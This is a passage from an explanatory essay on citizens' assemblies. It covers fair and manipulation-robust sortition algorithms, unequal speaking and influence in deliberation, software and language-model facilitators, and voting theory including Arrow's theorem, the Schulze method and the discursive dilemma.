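Unequal chances of selection give some volunteers a reason to lie. In the pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, a graduate who hides her degree competes with only 20 others for five places, which raises her chance from 6.25 to almost 24 per cent. Organisers could ask about diplomas, but attitude quotas are probably the easiest to cheat, because organisers cannot check whether someone who claims to be unconcerned about climate change is telling the truth.

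LEXIMIN can make the problem worse because, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, it raises low chances of selection without regard for how high the others become. A volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can sometimes guarantee a place by misreporting their own. An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible. This gives the best protection against lying, but it often leaves many people with no chance of selection.

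Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, Goldilocks, which minimises

highest chance ÷ average chance + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The first term grows when somebody's chance of selection is too high, and the second when somebody's is too low. γ sets the weight of the second term, and they mainly use 1. In most of the real pools they tested, Goldilocks nearly matched LEXIMIN on the lowest chance and Minimax on the highest. This was better than their theory guaranteed, since a pool might not allow both.

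Volunteers also need a way to know that the draw was honest. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped to turn LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many panels included them, and someone on 60 panels had a 6 per cent chance of being selected. Baharav and Flanigan found that they could convert Goldilocks's probabilities in the same way with little or no worsening of the highest and lowest chances.

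### People with several traits at once

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* points out that a group can meet its quotas for women and for young people without including enough young women, since all the young members might be men. A quota for each combination of traits would prevent this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as traits are added. The French assembly's categories for gender, age, occupation, education, type of settlement and region allow more than 24,000 combinations for 150 places, although some, such as retired 16-year-olds, are implausible.

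*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) examines how far selection algorithms can improve proportional representation of groups defined by combinations of traits while keeping each person's chance of selection fair. In the one pool where Flanigan and colleagues checked, LEXIMIN represented groups defined by two traits about as accurately as LEGACY did.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, trace part of the problem to the small number of panels over which LEXIMIN and its relatives hold their lottery. Some volunteers may almost always be chosen together, and others almost never. Their own algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability. The result is the same as drawing names blindly, rejecting any panel that breaks a quota and starting again until one is valid, which would take hopelessly long without their shortcuts. MaxEntropy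 managed it for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

De Azevedo and Gölz simulated an overlooked trait by removing one category of quotas, such as age, and checking whether the selected panels met those quotas anyway. MaxEntropy's panels did so more often than those of the earlier method, and they also tended to contain a wider mix of trait combinations. However, MaxEntropy makes individuals' chances of selection somewhat less equal. In the pool of ten above, making all 13 pairs equally likely leaves two people with only a 7.7 per cent chance. A second version of the algorithm lets organisers recover much of the equality by setting a target chance for each volunteer, and is otherwise as random as possible.

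Choosing more randomly among the volunteers is probably the better default for organisers who worry about traits they have not measured, but it can't correct for who volunteers. If few Conservatives volunteer, for example, a more random choice will not add the Conservatives who stayed out of the pool.

Some groups are too small to be due a whole seat on any single panel. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population deserves 0.3 seats on a panel of 30, but three seats over ten such panels. For permanent assemblies with changing members, *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) sets separate standards of representation for each panel and for all the panels together. A stricter version also requires the panels selected so far to be representative together at every point, so that a small group does not have to wait until the last panel for a seat.

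### Traits, opinions and arguments

All these methods compare how common certain traits are in the panel and in the public. The French climate assembly did fairly well by that measure. Its proportions of men and women and of most age groups were close to the census figures. But it underrepresented people without the baccalauréat, the French secondary-school diploma, who made up 41 per cent of the assembly and 50 per cent of the population. It also overrepresented the Paris region, which had 25 per cent of the members and 18 per cent of the population.

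Fabre and colleagues also compared opinions by giving members a questionnaire on the first day and asking about 2,000 other French people many of the same questions in 2020. The members were somewhat more favourable to climate policies, more likely to say that France should take the lead, and more trusting. Although the assembly was demographically close to the public, 87 per cent of its members believed that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about 30 per cent of the public.

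Fabre and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to selection, because a first day among pleasant strangers may have raised members' trust. Members were also slightly less keen than the public on redistributing wealth, so the differences did not all point in one political direction. Fabre and colleagues conclude that the assembly was broadly representative, partly because the public supported every proposal in their survey except a lower motorway speed limit. That support is weaker evidence than the comparison of first-day opinions, because an unrepresentative group can also propose popular ideas.

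A well-selected assembly can still disagree with the public later, because its members have spent days on evidence that most voters never saw. Deliberation would have little purpose if it could not change their answer. Policy Exchange's *Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), a critical report from a British think tank, argues that assemblies are poor predictors of later popular votes and attributes this to both their membership and their group dynamics. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers need to know what members thought before they began.

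A third possibility is to represent arguments. In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose selecting members to represent discourses, or shared ways of understanding an issue. A discourse includes assumptions about who has the power to act, what motivates them and which relationships are natural. On crime, for example, people who share one discourse see offenders as rational and responsive to deterrence, while those who share another look for social causes.

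Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that discourses do not need seats in proportion to their supporters. A good objection is useful however few people hold it. Proportional seats can do harm, because groups that begin with a shared leaning tend to move further in the same direction when they talk. A minority view may need more than its proportional share of seats to prevent this.

A small random group can easily miss a minority discourse. If 5 per cent of people hold one, a random group of 15 has a 46 per cent chance of including none of them. The risk almost disappears with 150 members, but large assemblies do much of their talking in small groups, where the discourse may again be missing. Demographic quotas are an unreliable remedy, since people with different demographic characteristics may think alike. In a study of Russian political attitudes in the 1990s, the two people who best matched a discourse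 that favoured economic development under authoritarian rule were a student and a construction worker.

That study used Q methodology, which Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend as one way to find representatives. Researchers collect 35 to 60 statements about an issue and ask people to sort them from "most agree" to "most disagree". They then use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find a few common patterns in how people sorted the statements, and interpret each pattern as a discourse. The people whose answers match a pattern most closely are candidates to represent it.

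This gives researchers a lot of influence, because their choice of statements affects which discourses they find. Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the danger of empowering an unaccountable elite of social scientists and suggest using several methods as a check. The people selected might also be unusually single-minded, since most people draw on more than one discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore consider separate chambers for members strongly committed to one discourse and members who draw on several.

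A panel with equal numbers from each discourse would be good for testing a proposal against every serious objection. However, its majority vote would not indicate what an informed public would want, because the organisers would have fixed the balance of opinion in advance. The proportions matter much more when an assembly settles close questions by voting, as the Irish assembly did on cannabis.

### Extra places for affected minorities

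The same tension arises when organisers consider oversampling, which means giving a group more places than its share of the population. On a proportional panel of 50, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have one seat. That member might fall ill, and can sit at only one table at a time. Other members may treat that person's opinion as the view of the whole group. Adding two or three members from the same group would reduce these problems.

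Climate Assembly UK used oversampling on a small scale. It chose 105 members to match the population closely and used five more places for groups that were very small or more likely to drop out, including people from Northern Ireland. The French organisers recruited two people in deep poverty through a charity rather than by lottery.

A stronger argument for oversampling is that some people have more at stake. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies* describes a survey experiment with about 3,000 people in the UK. Some read about an assembly chosen entirely at random, and others read about one that reserved half its places for those most affected by climate change or climate policy, such as young people or energy workers. The second group considered their assembly more legitimate. Anthony Kevins, who led the research, had expected the opposite. The result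 weakens the claim that the public insists on an equal chance of selection, but respondents were judging a description and might feel differently after a real assembly had narrowly voted against them.

Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. In Vilnius this could have meant residents who breathe traffic fumes or residents who cannot get to work without a car, and the choice would have favoured one side before deliberation began. Extra members can also swing a close vote. One vote decided the Irish cannabis ballot, so one additional person could have produced a tie and two could have reversed the result. Organisers could publish the count with and without the extra members, but with only a few of them this could reveal how they voted.

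Oversampling is easiest to defend at the invitation stage. Sending more letters to deprived areas helps bring people into the pool who would otherwise be scarce, and the quotas still determine the final balance. For groups too small to gain a proper voice this way, organisers can hold a separate meeting and send its conclusions to the main assembly. Paolo Spada and his co-author favour combining several mini-publics to address failures of inclusion, in an article announced in DemocracySpot's *New publication*. A separate meeting lets the affected group work out its own case without being outnumbered, and it doesn't change the balance of votes in the assembly. However, the group's members cannot answer objections in person unless some of them also attend the main assembly as witnesses.

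## Do members have an equal say once they are in the room?

Quotas and extra places determine who becomes a member, but members can still differ greatly in how much they speak and how much notice others take of them. Under the OECD guidelines, members should have an equal opportunity to speak. An evaluator could also ask whether members spoke for equal lengths of time, whether the group took each of them seriously, and whether they had equal influence on the result.

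### Five minutes each

Suppose six members of a city assembly have to recommend an hourly parking charge for the city centre. Each privately writes down a figure. They then talk for half an hour, with a facilitator giving everyone exactly five minutes, and settle on £6.

| Member | Minutes spoken | Replies from others | Figure before | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, night cleaner | 5 | 0 | £1 | £5 |
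| Ben, student | 5 | 1 | £2 | £4 |
| Carla, shop assistant | 5 | 1 | £2 | £4 |
| Dev, bus driver | 5 | 2 | £3 | £3 |
| Ewa, nurse | 5 | 2 | £3 | £3 |
| Frank, retired engineer | 5 | 9 | £7 | £1 |

The result is £6, twice the average opening figure, and only Frank started near £6. Early on, Ana says that people who finish work after midnight have no bus and must drive, but nobody responds. Twenty minutes later, Frank suggests ending the charge at 10 p.m. to help night workers, and the others discuss his idea with interest.

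Checking whether members had the opportunity to speak would reveal no problem here. It would reveal even less in a group without a timekeeper, because a rule that anyone may speak doesn't show who feels able to. Speaking time is easy to measure, but a minute of small talk counts as much as a minute of argument. Some people also say little because someone else has already made their case.

Replies are a better sign of whether members are taken seriously, though a count of replies includes hostile ones as well as helpful ones, and a point may go unanswered because everybody accepts it. Evaluators can ask members whether they felt heard, but a courteous group can make people feel heard and then ignore what they said.

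Influence is the hardest to measure. Frank's figure was closest to the result, but the group may have been moved by a briefing paper rather than by him. If he did persuade the others, he may have had the best reasons, and members are supposed to be persuaded by good reasons. So equal influence is a poor target for any single group. Influence that depends on a person's standing would be unfair, but one discussion can hardly ever show it. Researchers can look for it by comparing many groups to see whether the same kinds of people keep prevailing.

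### Whose way of talking sounds reasonable

The American political scientist Lynn Sanders doubted that members would have an equal say. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she argued that calls for deliberation bring expectations of calm, reserve and concern for the whole community. Others listen more readily to people who are already practised at presenting their views this way, while someone with an equally good case may sound emotional or self-interested. Sanders also thought that deliberation needs mutual respect from the start and cannot produce it alone, so holding more discussions could reinforce existing inequalities.

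The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related objection. Scudder (2015) summarises both as holding that admitting only rational argument favours people in power, including white men, over groups that use other means, such as emotional speech. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also disputes the idea that citizens must set aside their particular loyalties and affiliations when they deliberate. If Ana had set aside her situation as a night cleaner, she would have left out the one thing the others did not know.

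Young wanted to keep argument but add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to it, according to *Elements of communicative democracy*, a set of course notes on her work from Internet: Knowledge and Community. Greeting means openly acknowledging the other people in the discussion. Rhetoric includes emotional and figurative language suited to the audience, and storytelling conveys experiences that listeners have not had. Young thought these forms help people who share few assumptions understand one another.

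Many defenders of deliberation have accepted much of this. John Dryzek, for example, would admit testimony, stories and rhetoric as long as they are not coercive and connect the particular case to something more general. Ana's account of getting home at 2 a.m. passes this test, because it bears on everyone who works nights. The Irish assembly on drugs heard testimony of this kind.

Protest is harder to fit into a meeting, since protesters may reject the agenda. The systemic approach counts protest outside the meeting as part of the deliberative system. In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), Young imagines an activist who refuses to deliberate with the powerful because the discussion would take existing inequalities for granted.

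Allowing more kinds of speech addresses the complaint about style better than the complaint about authority. Telling a moving story is also a skill, and Frank may be good at it. Listeners who discount a cleaner's arguments may discount her stories too. But researchers can test Sanders's claim that some kinds of people routinely speak more than others.

### Who speaks under which rule

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested this on 470 students and local residents at two sites in the United States. They formed 94 groups of five and randomly varied the number of women, from none to five, and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings to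 sharing everything equally, and the choice affected what members took home. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure speaking time exactly.

An equal share for each person would be 20 per cent. The average shares in the mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Average woman, majority rule | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, unanimity | Average man, unanimity |
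|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Men spoke significantly more than women in groups with one, two or three women under majority rule, and in groups with three or four women under unanimity. Women never spoke significantly more than men. The differences remained when Karpowitz and colleagues controlled for members' views on redistribution and for whether most of the group already agreed with them. This makes it unlikely that women spoke less merely because others had made their points.

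Karpowitz and colleagues predicted most of this pattern. Under majority rule a group can ignore its minority, so women gain when there are more of them. Under unanimity any member can block the decision, which encourages groups to include everyone. That helps a lone man as much as a lone woman, and he starts from a stronger position. The table supports this explanation, because under unanimity the average woman's share hardly changes with the number of women, while the average man's share rises as men become scarcer. The exception is majority rule with three women, where they expected near equality and found a gap of nine points. They suggest that women may need a large majority, or that the result is noise.

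Speaking time also mattered for influence. After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member of the group. In groups with three or four women, a woman came top 73 per cent of the time under majority rule and 53 per cent under unanimity. In groups with one or two women, the figures were 13 per cent under majority rule, where a lone woman never came top, and 25 per cent under unanimity. If men and women had come top in proportion to their numbers, a woman would have done so in about 70 per cent of the first set of groups and just under 30 per cent of the second. So women had roughly their share of top places under majority rule when they were numerous and under unanimity when they were few.

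These votes measure reputation, which can differ from influence on the decision. If Frank's colleagues had voted, they would probably have credited him with the idea about night workers. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant examine interruptions, which come closer to measuring whether people were taken seriously. In groups with few women and majority rule, women received more negative than positive interruptions, and both they and others then saw the interrupted women as less influential. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones when groups required unanimity or had many women.

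Karpowitz and colleagues advise groups to decide unanimously when women are outnumbered and by majority when women are a large majority. This advice is hard to apply to a citizens' assembly, because quotas usually make about half the members women. The closest conditions in groups of five are those with two or three women. In those conditions, the gaps were four and seven points under unanimity and six and nine under majority rule. These figures slightly favour unanimity, but each comes from only six to nine groups.

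Organisers could create tables of four women and one man that decide by majority. But in an assembly with equal numbers of men and women, every such table leaves another with four men and one woman, which would need unanimity. Unanimity also lets one stubborn member block a decision, and an assembly that splits 39 to 38 will not reach it. A sensible compromise would be to seek unanimity when small groups draft proposals and to vote in the full assembly, though the experiment did not test that combination.

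All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and the groups had no facilitator. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) cites several studies of face-to-face deliberation in which women spoke at least as much as men, so the gender gap is not inevitable. An assembly can check whether it has one by recording its discussions.

### Facilitators and separate meetings

A trained facilitator is the usual remedy for unequal participation. Unlike a timekeeper, a good facilitator could have paused the discussion after Frank's suggestion, pointed out that Ana had raised the problem first, and asked her to say more. But Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often concentrate on airing a range of views, pay less attention to equal speaking time, and pay hardly any to gender.

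There is little evidence on what facilitators achieve. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of online deliberation, found few studies of gender and facilitation. One of them, by Kennedy and colleagues, found that the facilitator's gender affected the outcome of discussions. It also suggested that text discussion may suit women because nobody can interrupt, but people over 65 and people who were not white were less active in it. A format can reduce one inequality while leaving or creating another, and an evaluator who compares only men and women will miss differences by age or race.

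Another remedy is to let disadvantaged members talk among themselves first. In the experiment, women spoke for longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority, and men gained nothing comparable from all-male groups. At a separate meeting, Ana could also learn that other night workers share her problem. The experiment did not test whether women who had met separately had more influence in a mixed group afterwards, which is what matters for the assembly's decision. Like-minded groups also tend to become more extreme, so organisers have to watch for that.

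### Queues, prompts and artificial facilitators

Software can enforce speaking rules in far more discussions than trained staff could. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform that Stanford University developed for deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. It hosts video discussions, ideally with 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator. Members click a button to join a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock, but must then wait before interrupting again. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt on screen, so nobody has to single them out in front of the group.

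The queue gives everyone the same access to the floor, but it can't make members speak for the same amount of time. A member who takes ten full turns gets seven and a half minutes, and one who takes two gets a minute and a half. The developers tried a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but preferred the simple one because people could see how it worked. Access also depends on things outside the software, such as a good internet connection and a quiet room at home.

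The platform randomly skips some prompts, which allows an unusually good test of their effect. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compares 27,899 prompts that appeared with 5,222 that were skipped. People asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4 per cent of cases after a prompt and in 6.4 per cent after a skipped one. The first prompt had the largest effect, and by the fourth the effect had disappeared. A language model rated contributions made after a prompt about as highly as those made after a skipped one. One of its criteria rewarded examples and anecdotes, a standard that Sanders and Young would presumably support.

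The effect is real but small, about four extra requests to speak for every hundred prompts. Some of those people might have spoken a minute later anyway. The comparison also does not show whether total speaking time became more equal or whether anyone listened to what was said.

In a Finnish trial that Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the automated platform. On average, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This is encouraging for organisers who cannot afford moderators, but the formats could still have differed greatly in who did the talking.

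Unlike a queue, a language model can take part in the conversation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with groups of three who discussed by text how to divide real money among charities. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people each took part in three five-minute discussions. One had no facilitator, one had a model that mainly summarised, and one had a model that stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

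Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed no clear sign of more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages that each group's members sent. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising model and 2.14 with the other, and these differences are well within the margin of error. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same mismatch in both this work and an earlier live study by Alsobay and colleagues. Three strangers chatting for five minutes may not have had much inequality to correct, so the result is less informative about a weekend assembly. It does show that members' impressions of inclusion are weak evidence of equal participation.

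The facilitators also affected the decisions. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising model, and 5.5 points less with the other model, than without a facilitator. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the models gave unusual proposals more influence by repeating them. In the parking discussion, a facilitator that mentioned Frank's £7 in every summary could have had the same effect without expressing an opinion. An evaluator who compared only members with one another would miss this influence, because the facilitator is not a member.

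Software can also supply a missing argument directly. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a program that joined ten-minute discussions and asked whether the group had considered a particular argument. The program widened the range of arguments that groups covered. A program like this could have made sure the six members discussed night workers, but it would not have made them more likely to answer Ana.

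## What makes a method of combining views sound?

Once members have spoken, somebody has to turn their views into a decision. With three or more options, even an honest count by majority can fail to produce one. Suppose nine members of a city assembly rank a low parking charge (A), a medium one (B) and a high one (C):

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (low) | B (medium) | C (high) |
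| 3 | B (medium) | C (high) | A (low) |
| 2 | C (high) | A (low) | B (medium) |

The last two members want a high charge to pay for better buses. If the city won't raise that much, they would rather keep parking cheap.

When the charges are compared in pairs, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Whichever charge the assembly adopts, a majority would prefer another. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is coherent. This majority cycle is also called Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

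A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C is adopted. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. The chair can get any of the three options adopted by saving it for the last vote.

### Arrow's theorem

Changing the counting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning members' rankings into a group ranking can always meet five modest conditions:

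- It accepts any rankings the members submit.
- It gives a complete and coherent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's ranking always decides the group's.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how members order those two.

The last condition is the most disputed. In the parking example, suppose a rule picks A. If B is then withdrawn, C beats A by 5 to 4, so removing a losing option changes the winner. The same happens if the rule picks B or C, because each charge loses to one of the others. Any rule that follows the majority when only two options remain therefore has this weakness. However, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that without the condition, agenda manipulation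 and strategic voting are no longer ruled out.

Some rules are better than others despite Arrow's theorem, and many sets of ballots cause no trouble. Organisers still have to choose which failures they can tolerate.

### The Schulze method, step by step

A common minimum requirement is that a rule should elect the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head-to-head, whenever there is one. In the Irish cannabis ballot, legalisation cannot have been one, because it lost to the health-led response in the last round, which was head-to-head. The published figures do not show whether the health-led response was a Condorcet winner, because they omit its comparisons with the other three options.

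The Schulze method elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When there is a cycle, it compares chains of victories. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the strength of a chain as the strength of its weakest link. If A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6. For each pair of options, the method finds the strongest chain in each direction and ranks the option with the stronger chain higher.

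| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: links of 7 and 5, so 5 | A above B |
| A and C | A to B to C: links of 6 and 7, so 6 | C to A: 5 | A above C |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: links of 5 and 6, so 5 | B above C |

The low charge wins, and the full ranking is A, B, C. The result overrules only the smallest majority, the five members who preferred C to A. In the table, the strength of each link is the number of votes on the winning side. Schulze also allows other measures, such as the margin of victory, which gives the same result here. He proves that the group ranking is always coherent, so there is always at least one winner, although ties are possible.

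By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members used the method in October 2026. Most are private associations, such as the Debian software project, but the Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016.

### When participants write the options

Organisers who write a ballot themselves can leave out duplicates, but when participants submit the options or a language model drafts them, some may differ by only a few words. Suppose five of the nine members prefer a low charge to a high one, and the ballot lists two low charges, £1.00 and £1.10. If three of the five put £1.00 first and two put £1.10 first, the high charge wins a count of first preferences with four votes.

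Duplicates can also help an option. Suppose instead that five members prefer the high charge, and the assembly gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Everyone slightly prefers £1.00 to £1.10. The high charge gets 10 points from its five supporters. The £1.00 charge gets 8 points from its four supporters and 5 from the other members' second places, so it wins with 13. Without the £1.10 option, the high charge would have won 5 to 4.

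Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. A rule is independent of clones if adding more of them cannot help or hurt the clones as a group. Schulze obtained this property by modifying an older rule, MinMax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. For example, three wordings of a low charge might each beat the high charge by 5 to 4, and beat one another in a cycle by 6 to 3. Each wording's worst defeat is then larger than the high charge's, so MinMax picks the high charge. The Schulze method breaks a tie among the three wordings and picks one of them.

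Schulze cites random simulations in which the two rules agreed almost 99 per cent of the time. The difference may matter more than that figure suggests, because people who can write options can deliberately create cases where the rules disagree. Both the Habermas Machine and Habermolt use the Schulze method to choose among drafted statements.

Another reasonable requirement is that gaining support should never make an option lose. The elimination count used for the Irish cannabis ballot does not guarantee this. Suppose 17 people vote as follows:

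| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |

C has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters instead move A up to first place, B is eliminated, its four remaining ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Voting theorists call a rule monotone if ranking the winner higher can never make it lose. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the Schulze method as one of very few rules that are both monotone and independent of clones. The only other well-established rule it names is Ranked Pairs, which builds a group ranking by accepting the largest majorities first.

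The elimination count is easier to follow. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) applies a stricter test, which a method passes only if people could readily see that adding or withdrawing a clone makes no difference. Elimination counts and Ranked Pairs pass because they proceed in natural rounds, but the Schulze method fails. Ease of understanding matters for assemblies, since a member complained about even the simpler Irish ballot.

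Independence of clones also gives less protection than it may seem to. If one member ranks the high charge between £1.00 and £1.10, the two low charges are no longer clones and the guarantee no longer applies. Whatever the counting rule, forty similar statements are tedious to rank, and an option that nobody wrote cannot win.

### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

An assembly's report usually gives findings as well as recommendations. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that majority votes can make such a report contradict itself. In one of their examples, three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

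| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly, but the court as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract, and judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, so only judge 3 accepts both premises. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

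The court can vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results, which makes the defendant liable. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant is not liable. It could also keep the vote against liability and reject one of the premises, but that would overrule the majority who accepted that premise.

Voting on the reasons gives the group a position it can explain and apply to later cases. A government that receives a recommendation without agreed reasons has little to guide it when circumstances change. But List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger was serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable, and each rejects a different one of these conditions. Two of the three therefore accept each condition, so voting on the reasons would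 impose a sacrifice that all three oppose.

Voting on reasons also gives members an incentive to misreport what they think. Judge 1 believes that the contract was valid but that the defendant did not break it. If the court derives its verdict from votes on the reasons, judge 1 can prevent a finding of liability by voting that the contract was invalid. Voting only on the conclusion removes this incentive.

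It also matters whether members agree on which reasons are relevant. Judges have legal doctrine to settle this, but assembly members may support the same bus lane for different reasons, such as cleaner air or faster journeys. Requiring them to agree on common premises could then defeat a proposal that most of them want. Voting on reasons is probably better for questions with an agreed test, and voting on conclusions for questions where members can reach the same answer for different reasons.

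The problem extends beyond simple majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats all members alike and applies the same rule to each proposition. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but they compare the two in *Aggregating sets of judgments* and explain that neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

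### What discussion can do before the count

Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma both assume that members might hold any combination of views. If discussion makes the troublesome combinations less common, ordinary voting is less likely to run into these problems. Miller argued in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) that discussion tends to do this, and Dryzek and List developed the idea in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003).

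Discussion can lead people to agree on how to understand a choice even if they still disagree about what to do. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) calls this agreement at a meta-level and distinguishes it from substantive agreement. List and colleagues give the example of a group discussing energy. Its members may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal cheapest and dirtiest, wind cleanest and most expensive, and natural gas in between. They can still disagree about which is best, but anyone who favours coal will put gas second and wind last, and nobody will put gas last.

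Rankings are single-peaked when each person has a favourite point on a shared line and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If everyone's ranking fits the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Members also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, provided all the rankings fit the line.

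In the parking example, seven of the nine rankings already fit a line from low to high. The other two put the high charge first and the medium charge last. If discussion convinced those two members that a medium charge would pay for at least some better buses, they would rank the charges C, B, A. B would then beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, which would remove the cycle. First preferences would still be split 4 to 3 to 2, so members would agree no more than before on which charge is best.

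A similar condition prevents the discursive dilemma. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority judgements stay consistent if members can be lined up so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The three judges cannot be lined up this way because each is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

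### Testing the idea in deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings rankings closer to single-peaked. They calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one common line. In the parking example this share is seven ninths, and it would rise to 1 if the two exceptions changed their rankings as described.

The data came from nine deliberative polls in which people ranked three to five options before and after deliberating. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the Australian head of state and the sharing of property taxes among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. The researchers sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

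| Issues | Number | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate salience | 3 | +0.116 |
| High salience | 3 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | +0.101 |

The share rose most on tax sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. It fell from 0.828 to 0.776 on the Australian head of state, which had already been the subject of a national referendum campaign. List and colleagues had expected little effect on prominent issues, because people would already have talked about them.

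The rise did not come from people converging on the same favourite, since an index of agreement on first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. People became more alike in how they ordered the options without agreeing more on the best one, which supports List's distinction.

Participants could have copied their rankings from politicians they trusted. To examine this, List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The average rise was 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that learning mattered, although people who learn a lot may also differ in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from New Haven, where researchers varied whether groups discussed the airport or tax sharing first. The rise on tax sharing occurred largely or entirely while each group was discussing it.

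All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so there were no cycles for it to remove. Rankings also remained far from perfectly single-peaked. Averaged across the issues, the share of participants whose rankings fit the best common line rose from about 0.51 before deliberation to 0.61 afterwards. Six of the nine polls were about electricity in Texas, which makes the results harder to generalise. Deliberation clearly helps on some issues, but groups still need a counting rule that can handle a cycle.

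A result can also be closer to single-peaked without being better. Someone might rank gas last because it makes a country depend on foreign suppliers, a reason unrelated to the trade-off between cost and the environment. If the group settles on that trade-off as the way to see the issue, the person may drop a sensible concern, which would count as progress on this measure.

### When a majority is likely to be right

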